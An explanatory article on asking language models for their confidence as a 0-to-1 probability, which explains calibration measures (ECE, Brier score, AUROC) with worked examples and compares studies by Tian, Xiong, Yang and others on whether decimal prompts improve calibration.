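# Asking language models for confidence as a probability from 0 to 1, and whether it improves calibration

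## What it means to ask a model for a probability, and how the reply is scored

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When it answers a question, it can also give a number or label for how likely the answer is to be right. This is its stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence. People use it to decide which answers to check by hand, when to pass a question to an expert, and how far one program should rely on another's output. It is useful for these decisions only if it roughly matches how often the answers are right, so about 80 in 100 of the answers marked 80% should be right. Researchers call this match calibration. Language models tend to state confidence that is too high.

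An easy way to try to improve a model's calibration is to ask for its confidence as a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 instead of the usual percentage, label or general "confidence score". Experiments can test whether this works, and their results are easier to understand if the reader knows what the request changes and how the replies are scored.

### One question, three requests

Suppose a model is asked what year the Suez Canal opened and how confident it is in its answer. Depending on the format the prompt specifies, it might answer "1869" and give its confidence as "80%", as "0.8" on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0, or as "high", chosen from five labels running from "very low" to "very high". Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) tested all of these formats, along with a letter scale from A to E, in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*. Percentages and decimals convert into each other exactly. To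 score the labels, the paper assigned them evenly spaced values from 0.1 to 0.9, so "high" counts as 0.7 and no label can express 0.8.

The main advantages of asking a model for a probability are practical. The reply is ordinary text, so the method works on any model with a text interface, and it adds only a few tokens to the answer. One of the two main alternatives is to take the probability the model assigned to each token of its answer and combine these into one figure. The other is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree.

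Both methods have drawbacks. Most deployed models do not expose token probabilities (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*). Token probabilities also depend on phrasing, since a fact that can be put in five ways has its probability spread over all five. Repeated sampling multiplies the cost of a query by the number of samples. Asking the model for a probability is cheaper than repeated sampling and may also give better numbers. An early paper, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), found that stated confidence was typically better calibrated than token-based probabilities in ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude.

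### Why the form of the number should not matter, and might

The idea that decimals could improve calibration is odd, because 0.8 and 80% are the same number. If a model's calibration changes when the prompt asks for decimals, the cause has to be how the model processes the request or which tokens it tends to write.

People say "I'm 100% sure" loosely, but hardly anyone says "I'm 1.0 sure", so asking for a decimal may change how a model reads the request, steering it toward the kind of text in which such numbers stand for frequencies. This is a guess about training data and would need an experiment to support it. There is more support for the idea that the scale matters because it changes which tokens the model writes. Dai and Wang (2026) suspect in *Beyond 0–100* that token-level biases shape stated confidence as much as any real self-evaluation does, partly because models return to a handful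 of round numbers. A habit of writing "95" after the word "confidence" might not carry over to writing "0.95".

Experiments on models' internal states suggest where a confidence request could act. Kumaran and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, showed the open model Gemma 3 27B a question and its own earlier answer, followed by a request for a confidence rating. They then copied the model's internal state at the line break just after the answer from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. So the internal state already contained an evaluation of the answer before the model processed the request for a rating. The effect was partial, and the team allows that other mechanisms contribute. If the finding holds generally, changing the scale in a request that comes after the answer would mainly affect how the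 model translates an existing estimate into tokens. A request that comes before the answer, as in most single-message prompts, could also affect the estimate itself.

The last step can go badly wrong, as Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) show in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They asked five small Qwen2.5 models for confidence on the same questions in different formats. The rank correlation between an integer from 0 to 100 and a choice among five labels was 0.126, where 1 would mean that the two formats ranked the answers in the same order and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. Part of the reason is that 13,121 of the 15,000 integer replies were 90 or higher, which leaves little order to compare. Labels also don't translate exactly into numbers, so the result does not show whether decimals and percentages would disagree in the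 same way. Still, the low correlation makes it hard to assume that a model has one fixed confidence and prints it in whatever format the prompt requests.

### Three measures and ten answers

To score stated confidence one needs two things for each answer: the confidence *c*, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome *z*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration in the strict sense means that

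$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{stated confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c.$$

Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. A single answer marked 0.8 is either right or wrong, so it cannot be well or badly calibrated.

Take a model that has answered ten questions, six of them correctly, with these confidences:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
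|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The usual recipe sorts the *N* answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin, and weights it by the number of answers *n* in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

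For the ten answers, with each confidence level as its own bin, this gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.22. The model's confidence differs from its accuracy by 22 percentage points on average. The model is overconfident in every bin, so the ECE equals its average confidence (0.82) minus its overall accuracy (0.60).

With real data the bins are wider, and researchers choose how many to use, which can change the ECE considerably. Yang and colleagues use 20, and many other papers use 10. When Ghosh and colleagues went from 15 bins to 10, the ECE of one of their signals, a classifier that reads the model's internal states, dropped from 0.0500 to 0.0338 on the same data. This alone makes small ECE differences between two prompts suspect. An ECE is also suspect when the replies cluster on a few round numbers and leave most bins empty.

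**The Brier score** skips the bins and takes the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2$$

A right answer at 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01, and a wrong one has a squared error of 0.81. At 0.8 the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.64, and the wrong answer at 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25. The total is 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 + 0.25 = 2.46, and about a third of it comes from the one wrong answer at 0.9. Dividing the total by the 10 answers gives a Brier score of 0.246.

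The squaring has a purpose. If an answer has a true chance *p* of being right and the model states *q*, the expected cost is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest exactly when *q* = *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule: honest reporting is the best strategy, and the only best one. (It is also why the Brier score can serve as a reward in training.) ECE does not have the property.

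**AUROC**, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is about order only. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The convention, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) gives it, is to count ties as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

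Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. A pair scores 1 point if the right answer has the higher confidence and half a point if the two are tied. The wrong answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. A right answer at 0.9 ties with one of them and is higher than the other three, which gives 3.5 points, so the four right answers at 0.9 score 14. A right answer at 0.8 is lower than one, ties with two and is higher than the last, which gives 2 points, so the two right answers at 0.8 score 4. The AUROC is 18/24 = 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

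AUROC depends only on how confidence scores rank the answers, so adding or subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change it. That makes it the fairer measure when a score was not meant as a probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used it to compare stated confidence with token probabilities for the same answers, across 20 pairings of models and question sets. Stated confidence averaged an AUROC of 0.702. Token probabilities averaged 0.568 when Kim and Kang measured them after the bare question, and 0.757 when they measured them after the prompt that had produced the answer. Which signal scored higher therefore depended on the prompt used to measure token probabilities, a detail that papers do not always report.

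### Zero error without information

If the model instead gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.6, its overall accuracy, its ECE would be 0, a perfect score, because all the answers would fall into one bin where confidence equals accuracy. Yet its AUROC would be 0.5, because every pair would be a tie, and a user would learn only that the model is right 60% of the time. With the original confidences, a user could check only the five answers below 0.9 and catch three of the four mistakes. A constant confidence gives the user no way to choose which answers to check.

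Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested the same idea by simulating 100,000 questions of random difficulty with ten answers each. An estimator that always gave 0.5 scored an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. A second estimator, which reported how easy each question was and ignored the answers, scored an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. So even a good AUROC does not prove that a model has judged the answer it gave, because it may only have recognized that the question was hard.

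The Brier score also behaves surprisingly here. The constant 0.6 earns 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, slightly better than the 0.246 of the model whose confidences were of some use. To see why, one has to take the score apart. If *a* is overall accuracy, and *k* runs over the levels of confidence in use, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

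where *a*ₖ is the share of right answers at confidence *c*ₖ. The calibration term is a squared relative of ECE, and lower is better. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between the levels, so it rewards a model for sorting its answers into better and worse ones. Uncertainty depends on accuracy alone and is greatest when half the answers are right.

For the ten answers, calibration is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.066. Resolution is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.060, and uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The score is therefore 0.066 − 0.060 + 0.24 = 0.246, as before. The model's overconfidence added slightly more to its score than its sorting of the answers subtracted. For the constant, both terms are zero, which leaves a score of 0.24.

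Miscalibration is easier to repair than a constant confidence, because no relabeling can make a constant separate right answers from wrong ones. Here, anyone with past results can relabel 0.9 as 0.8, 0.8 as 0.5 and 0.5 as 0, which brings the calibration term to zero and the Brier score to 0.18 while the AUROC stays at 0.75. In practice, ten answers would be far too few to fit such a table.

Real models show a milder form of the same thing. Ghosh and colleagues adjusted models' stated confidence for calibration, then compared it with agreement among ten sampled answers. The models answered 28% of the 842 questions correctly.

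| Signal | ECE (10 bins) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.0326 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.0680 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

Stated confidence has half the ECE because it stays close to the overall rate of success, but it also has half the resolution and a worse Brier score. The models have at most 7 billion parameters, so the size of the gap may not carry over to larger ones. At any size, though, a prompt that lowers ECE may have made the model report its uncertainty more accurately, or it may only have moved all the stated probabilities toward the average.

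### When the answers change and the confidence does not

ECE can also fall because a model becomes more accurate, even if its stated confidence does not change. If a model writes 0.9 after every answer and half its answers are right, its ECE is 0.4. If it improves until 80% are right and still writes 0.9 every time, its ECE is 0.1. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with constant confidence *q* and accuracy *a* no higher than *q*, ECE is *q* − *a* and the Brier score is *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*). In this example, the Brier score falls from 0.41 to 0.17. The AUROC stays at 0.5 because the model's confidence still does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

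They also looked for the effect in practice, across 40 comparisons between pairs of models. The difference in accuracy had a correlation of −0.670 with the difference in ECE, so the more accurate model tended to look better calibrated. Two years earlier, Yang, Tsai and Yamada had similarly found that larger models' better calibration came mostly from higher accuracy and little from reduced overconfidence.

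Comparing two prompts on a single model only partly removes this problem, because the prompt can change the answers. An instruction to reason first may turn wrong answers into right ones, and ECE will then improve even if the model writes the same confidence numbers as before. The simplest safeguard is to report accuracy and average confidence next to ECE. Yang, Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter one for pairs of models, which is to keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. This typically kept 78% of the questions in their experiments. An even stricter safeguard is to fix the answers and change only the request for confidence, which is possible when that request comes in a separate message.

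### What a prompt can change

That last possibility concerns the procedure by which the model produces its number. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. In two-round self-reflection, it answers first, then reviews the question and answer in response to a second message and rates its confidence. Either procedure can be used with any scale.

The procedure's effect may depend on the model. Instruct models are trained to follow instructions, but not specifically to reason at length. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, have learned to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) describes them using it to try alternative approaches and verify their answers. A reasoning model will usually reason even without being told to, so a prompt that omits this instruction is a different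 procedure for the two kinds of model.

A prompt for confidence can change three things: the procedure, the range and the wording. The range is the set of replies that the prompt allows (0 to 100, 0.0 to 1.0, or a list of labels). As for wording, "How confident are you in your answer?" and "What is the probability that your answer is correct?" are different questions, and either can be answered in percent or in decimals. Calling a prompt "the probability prompt" doesn't make clear which of the three has changed. The prompts in two studies show how the three combine. Yang, Tsai and Yamada wrote one of the studies, and the other is *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which compared three ways of asking on instruct and reasoning models.

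| Prompt | Range | Wording | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, basic | 0% to 100% | confidence | one round, no request to reason |
| Yang and colleagues, decimal | 0.0 to 1.0 | confidence | one round, no request to reason |
| Yang and colleagues, probability | 0.0 to 1.0 | probability | one round, no request to reason |
| Zeng and colleagues, plain | 0% to 100% | "confidence score" | one round, chain-of-thought |
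| Zeng and colleagues, probability | 0.0 to 1.0 | "confidence probability score" | one round, chain-of-thought |
| Zeng and colleagues, self-reflection | not stated; the sample reply shows 80% | "confidence score" | two rounds, reasoning in both |

Yang and colleagues' basic and decimal prompts differ only in range, so comparing them isolates its effect. Their decimal and probability prompts differ almost only in wording, while their basic and probability prompts differ in both. Zeng and colleagues' plain and probability prompts differ in range and in the word "probability", so either could explain a gain from one to the other. Their self-reflection prompt changes the procedure but keeps the percent sign, at least in its sample reply, so decimals could not explain an improvement over the plain prompt.

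## Two early studies that disagreed about stated confidence

In 2022, researchers mostly took a language model's confidence from its token probabilities. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) wanted the model to write out its confidence instead, and they expected it to need extra training to do this well. They tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on arithmetic. GPT-3 was much worse at arithmetic than people are, so it could not become well calibrated by copying how people talk about their own confidence.

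They made the training examples from GPT-3's own answers. For each kind of addition or subtraction problem, they measured how often GPT-3 was right and used that rate as the confidence for every answer of that kind. One example gives the sum 877 + 47, the correct answer 924, and a confidence of 59%, because GPT-3 got 59% of such sums right. They trained the model on about 2,700 examples, then tested it on other kinds of problems. They kept GPT-3's original answers throughout, so any improvement in calibration had to come from changes in the stated confidence.

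On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 100, the stated percentages had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.374 for the token probabilities of the answers and 0.341 for a constant confidence fitted to the training problems. On multiplication and division, the stated percentages scored 0.155, which was worse than the token probabilities (0.104) and about the same as the constant (0.153).

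Lin and colleagues also trained a version that chose among five names (John, Sam, Matt, Dan and Tom) instead of writing a percentage. It scored worse on the first test (0.290) and better on the second (0.127), so neither format was clearly superior. The names worked very slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest". For a model with this kind of training, the format is just a code it has learned. Most people who ask a model for its confidence are using one without this training, which has only its general training to go on when a prompt asks for "0.8", "80%" or "high".

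### Asking for a probability from 0.0 to 1.0

A year later, Tian and colleagues found that several commercial models could state fairly well-calibrated confidence with no special training. Their simplest prompt asked the model for its best guess, along with a probability from 0.0 to 1.0 that the guess was right, and told it to write nothing else. They tried it on GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the open model Llama 2 70B Chat.

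The questions tested factual recall. The team used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. The models answered in a few words, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

The team had reason to distrust these models' token probabilities because all five had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce responses people prefer. This encourages the model to put its probability on the most preferred answer, whereas the original training on text encourages it to match how often each answer occurs.

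A small example shows the difference. Suppose that 70% of the texts that address some question give answer A and 30% give answer B, and that the model gives A a probability of *q*. Training on text penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next, so the expected penalty is

$$-0.7\,\ln q - 0.3\,\ln(1-q),$$

which is smallest at *q* = 0.7. Now suppose that human raters give A a reward of *r*₁ and B a lower reward of *r*₂. The expected reward is

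$$q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_2,$$

which keeps rising until *q* = 1. In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so the probabilities become more extreme without reaching 1. Tian and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B before and after this training and found that its token probabilities had generally become less well calibrated.

This argument explains why token probabilities might be wrong but gives little reason to expect stated numbers to be right. The same training also affects which number the model writes. The team called the result surprising.

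Token probabilities were mostly unavailable, so the team estimated them by sampling. They asked each question ten times without requesting a confidence, took the most common answer, and used its share of the ten replies as its probability. They therefore compared stated confidence with agreement among samples. The two methods used different prompts, so they did not always score the same answers.

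In the table below, each cell gives the ECE of the sampled probability first and then the ECE of the stated one.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 → 0.068 | 0.256 → 0.234 | 0.451 → 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.024 | 0.219 → 0.201 | 0.445 → 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.049 | 0.216 → 0.265 | 0.432 → 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.204 | 0.409 → 0.345 |
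| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 → 0.071 | 0.266 → 0.196 | 0.405 → 0.386 |

According to the paper's abstract, stated confidence often reduced ECE "by a relative 50%". With the single-guess prompt, the reduction reached 50% in only three of the 15 cells, all on TriviaQA: GPT-3.5 (51%), GPT-4 (69%) and Llama 2 (53%). Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 cells, but the average reduction over all 15 was about 19%.

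The larger reductions came mostly from asking for several guesses with a probability for each, and from temperature scaling, which uses questions with known answers to fit a single number that makes all the confidences more or less extreme. After the team applied temperature scaling to both methods, the single-guess prompt had the lower ECE in all 15 cells, by at least half in seven of them. Only someone who has a set of questions with known answers can get this advantage.

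On TriviaQA, however, after temperature scaling, stated confidence had a worse Brier score than the sampled probability for every model except GPT-3.5. For Llama 2, stated confidence had a lower ECE than the sampled probability (0.067 versus 0.124) but a higher Brier score (0.186 versus 0.156). Either the stated numbers were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, or the single guesses were less accurate than the most common of ten answers, or both.

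Tian and colleagues compared decimals with phrases such as "almost certain" or "likely", which one prompt asked the models to choose from, but they did not test a percent scale. They converted the phrases into numbers using a survey in which 123 people had said what probability each one suggested. The phrases had a lower ECE than the decimals in eight of the 15 cells and a higher one in seven. The study is therefore weak evidence that decimals are better than words, and no evidence about how decimals compare with percentages.

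### Asking for a percentage

A month after that paper appeared, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) came to the much more negative conclusion that models are highly overconfident when they state their confidence. The final version (2024) covers GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two open models, Vicuna and LLaMA 2.

In their basic prompt, they ask the model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, followed by a percent sign. They explain that the confidence "indicates how likely you think your answer is true" and tell the model not to give an explanation. The paper's example question is how many bolts of fiber a robe takes if it needs two blue bolts and half as many white ones. The model replies "3, 85%".

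Most of the eight question sets required some reasoning. Two had math word problems, one involved working out dates, and another involved counting objects. Two tested common sense, and the last two had exam questions on law and business ethics.

Average ECE was 0.520 for GPT-3, 0.461 for Vicuna, 0.436 for LLaMA 2, 0.377 for GPT-3.5 and 0.180 for GPT-4. Average AUROC was also poor, at 0.513 for GPT-3, barely above chance, and 0.627 for GPT-4. Most stated values were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating people, since confidence expressions in text also tend to be multiples of 5, most often 95%.

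The paper also gives GPT-3.5's accuracy on five of the question sets. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence on each of these sets equals its accuracy plus the ECE.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Law | 0.455 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Dates | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
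| Common sense (StrategyQA) | 0.658 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| Business ethics | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.90 |

Accuracy ranged from 28% to 67%, but average confidence stayed between about 90% and 95%. A model that wrote "92%" after every answer would have had ECEs of 0.64, 0.47, 0.45, 0.26 and 0.25, almost the same as GPT-3.5's. So the ECE figures mainly reflect how hard the questions were. The math problems were especially hard because the model wasn't allowed to write out its steps. When Xiong and colleagues let GPT-3.5 reason first, its accuracy on these problems rose to about 80%.

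### How far the results really differed

Both studies tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their figures for these two models can be set next to each other. Averaged over question sets, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.230 with the decimal prompt and 0.377 with the percent prompt. For GPT-4, however, the averages were 0.192 and 0.180. The study known for good calibration and the study known for bad calibration got nearly the same result for the best model of the time. (Even this comparison is rough, because Tian and colleagues describe ECE as an average "(squared)" error, which may mean that they calculated it differently.)

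The studies reached opposite conclusions partly because they judged calibration by different standards. Tian and colleagues tested whether stated confidence was better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities. GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.350 on TruthfulQA, which counted as a success because its answer probabilities had an ECE of 0.445. Xiong and colleagues compared stated confidence with perfect calibration and treated any ECE above 0.25 as a serious failure. By that standard, all five models in the earlier study failed on TruthfulQA.

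Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than agreement among sampled answers, but Xiong and colleagues found the opposite. Xiong's team let GPT-3.5 reason before answering and compared its stated confidence with the agreement among five sampled answers. Agreement had a lower average ECE (0.187 against 0.250) and a much higher AUROC (0.730 against 0.564).

The studies may have disagreed because they used different kinds of questions. Mistakes in a calculation can lead to many different wrong results, so samples tend to disagree when the model is wrong. On the math word problems, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.927, while stated confidence had 0.548. But a model that has learned a common misconception will probably repeat it in most samples, so agreement will be high even though the answer is wrong. That would fit the poor results of sampling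 on TruthfulQA. Testing this explanation would require using both methods on both kinds of questions, which neither team did.

### The two prompts side by side

Both prompts ask for a single answer followed by a number, and both forbid explanations. They differ in much more than the scale.

| | Decimal prompt | Percent prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.0 to 1.0 | 0 to 100, with a percent sign |
| Name for the number | "probability" | "confidence" |
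| What it means | the probability that the guess is correct | how likely the model thinks its answer is true |
| Name for the answer | "best guess" | "answer" |
| Form of the answer | a few words | a number or an option letter |
| Layout of the reply | guess and probability on separate lines, each with its own label | answer and confidence on one line, under a shared label |
| End of the prompt | the question | the question, then a second request for an answer and a "confidence level" |

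Any of these differences could affect the number. For instance, the words "best guess" suggest that the answer may be wrong, which might make a model more cautious. The wordings are also less distinct than the labels "probability" and "confidence" suggest. The percent prompt explains confidence as a likelihood, so Yang and colleagues classify its wording as a mixture of the two. In their main text, Xiong and colleagues print another version of the prompt that describes confidence as a "degree of certainty", but their results come from the version in the appendix.

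Nobody seems to have considered the scale important at the time. When Xiong and colleagues adapted the earlier study's prompt for several guesses, they kept the word "probability" but changed "0.0 to 1.0" to "0% to 100%", and they did not test whether this made a difference.

The two studies had no question set in common, so they could not have shown the effect of scale even if their prompts had differed only in that respect. With the decimal prompt, the ECE of GPT-3.5 ranged from 0.068 on TriviaQA to 0.389 on TruthfulQA. With the percent prompt, it ranged from 0.224 on the easier set of math problems to 0.660 on the harder one. The gap between the model's two averages is 0.147, less than half the range within either study, so a different choice of questions could have removed or reversed it.

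The choice of models matters just as much. Kim and Kang used the single-guess decimal prompt on five newer open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their questions came from the three sets used in the 2023 study (TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA) and a fourth set of exam questions. Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433, compared with about 0.31 for token probabilities, which Kim and Kang could read directly. This reversed the 2023 result, in which stated confidence did better with the same prompt. Differences in grading and in how the teams obtained the answer probabilities may explain part of the reversal, but asking for a decimal does not guarantee good calibration.

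Other recent work on open models has also found severe overconfidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruct models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. In the worst cases in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token probability. The same paper found that some models often failed to state their confidence in a form that a program could read. An ECE calculated only from the readable replies does not reflect these failures.

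Yang and colleagues suspected that the two 2023 studies disagreed because they used different prompts. They ran both prompts on the same models and questions, with the same answer format for each type of question, and found that the decimal prompt gave better-calibrated confidence, especially in large models. But the prompts differed in both scale and wording, and either could explain the result. To find out whether the scale itself mattered, they had to change one part of a prompt at a time.

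## Yang et al. and the test of seventeen prompts

Yang and colleagues ran 17 prompts on 11 models and 10 question sets, for 1,870 combinations. They found that small models gained most from a simple request for the probability that the answer is correct. Larger models gained most from a long prompt that combined this request with a fuller description and five examples. Later researchers have cited the study as a reason to ask for a number between 0 and 1. However, the prompt that helped the small models differs from the basic one in more than its scale, so something other than the scale may explain the gain.

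### Models and questions

The models are all instruct models released between January and July 2024. Eight are open: two from Google's Gemma 1.1 family, two from Meta's Llama 3 and four from Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. The other three are OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The team left out the Falcon and Mistral families because it was hard to get them to reply in the right format, so the results cover models that follow formatting instructions fairly well.

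The team analyzed small and large models separately. All its conclusions about "tiny" models rest on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one from each open family. The seven "large" models are Llama 3 70B, three Qwen models with 32, 72 and 110 billion parameters, and three models from OpenAI, which has not published their sizes. The team excluded the eleventh model, Gemma 2B, from the analysis of prompts because its confidence scores were almost unrelated to whether its answers were right.

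Nine of the ten question sets are multiple choice, and the tenth, TriviaQA, requires a short written answer. The multiple-choice sets cover school science, common sense, social situations, logic, general knowledge and popular misconceptions. Two of them are the easy and hard parts of ARC, a collection of science questions. Another two are versions of TruthfulQA, one with a single correct option per question and one with several.

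Multiple choice makes severe miscalibration less likely because even a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Average accuracy on the ten sets ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9, and a model that always writes 0.9 can't have an ECE above 0.4 if it gets at least half the answers right. Xiong and colleagues found a much higher ECE on math word problems, which was possible only because GPT-3.5 got most of them wrong.

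Two of the sets, TriviaQA and the version of TruthfulQA with several correct options, also give partial credit. For an answer that earns half a point, "the probability that your answer is correct" has no exact meaning, so a model could reasonably write a low number or a middling one.

### How the team scored the replies

The question sets range from 299 questions, in the hard part of ARC, to 1,954. To keep the large sets from dominating, Yang et al. drew 1,000 questions from each set at random, allowing repeats. Each hard ARC question therefore appears more than three times on average, which gives that set the same weight as the others but adds no information about how models handle hard science questions.

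The team sorted the replies into 20 bins, each covering 0.05 of the scale. Most of these bins probably held few replies. In later experiments, Dai and Wang found that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of a model's replies on a scale from 0 to 100.

Chance also affects the score. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers, spread evenly over the 20 bins. Each bin then holds 50 answers, and random variation in how many are right produces an ECE of about 0.04. If the model instead writes 0.8 after every answer and is right 80% of the time, random variation produces an ECE of only about 0.01. For one model on one question set, chance therefore raises ECE slightly less for prompts that lead to few distinct values. Combining answers from several models or question sets makes this effect smaller.

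Combining answers can also hide errors. Suppose a model always writes 0.8, and it gets 90% right on an easy set and 70% on a hard one. Its ECE is 0.1 on each set. If all the answers go into the same bins, accuracy is 80% and the ECE is 0. More generally, if *w* is the share of a bin's answers that come from question set *d*, then

$$\Bigl|\sum_d w_d\,(\text{accuracy}_d - \text{confidence}_d)\Bigr| \;\le\; \sum_d w_d\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_d - \text{confidence}_d\bigr|.$$

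The left side is the gap after pooling, and the right side is the average of the separate gaps. They are equal only when the model is overconfident on all the sets or underconfident on all of them. Yang and colleagues write that they "aggregate" over question sets, models or prompts. They tried to give each set equal weight, which suggests that they pooled the answers. If so, the average ECE can be low even when the errors on individual sets are larger.

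They knew that a model could earn a perfect ECE by always stating its average accuracy, so they added two kinds of measure. The first concerns how varied the confidence scores are. It consists of the number of distinct values and their variance. The second compares the scores on one question set with the scores on all the sets together, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

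$$D = \sum_c p_{\text{set}}(c)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{set}}(c)}{p_{\text{all}}(c)}$$

Here *p*(*c*) is the share of replies that give the confidence *c*. For example, a model might give 0.9 in half of its replies overall and 0.7 in the other half, but give 0.9 for 20% of the questions in a hard set and 0.7 for the other 80%. The divergence for that set is then 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.19. If the model gave the same mix of confidences for every set, the divergence would be 0.

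Neither addition proves that the confidence is any good. A model that wrote random numbers would have a high variance. If the model in the example wrongly became more confident on the hard set, writing 0.9 for 80% of the questions, its divergence would again be 0.19. The team calls the usefulness of these measures debatable. They work best for detecting a model that gives nearly the same confidence every time.

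### What the prompts asked for

The team wrote ten of the prompts. The other seven were prompts from Tian et al. (2023) and Xiong et al. (2023), and variations on them. Every prompt included an instruction to write "NO ANSWER" if the model could not answer.

The prompts that matter most for the question of scale are these:

| Prompt | What it asks for | Label before the number |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | a "confidence score in percentage" that measures "how confident you are in your answer" | Confidence |
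| Decimal | the same score, but "between 0.0 and 1.0" | Confidence |
| Probability | "the probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that your answer is correct" | Probability |
| Combined | a "best guess" and a decimal from 0.0 to 1.0 for how probable it is that the guess is right "or plausible" | Probability |

Two more versions of the basic prompt replaced the percentage with letters or labels such as "very high". Another two kept the percentage and added either one or five examples of a question, an answer and a confidence. The last two used a longer description that told the model to consider "the task difficulty, your knowledge availability and other sources of uncertainty". One of these asked for a percentage and the other for a probability.

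The combined prompt, which the paper calls "combo", starts from Tian and colleagues' request for a best guess and a probability. It adds most of the longer description and then the five examples:

| Subject of the question | Example answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| What a fox was looking for in a forest | pretty flowers | 0.47 |
| Europe's largest silk producer | Environment of Italy | 0.89 |
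| The value of the 5 in 145,826 | 5 thousands | 0.77 |
| Moral arguments for corporate responsibility | publicity, insubstantial resources, mutual dependence | 0.24 |
| Why the Moon has no weather | the lack of magnetic poles | 0.08 |

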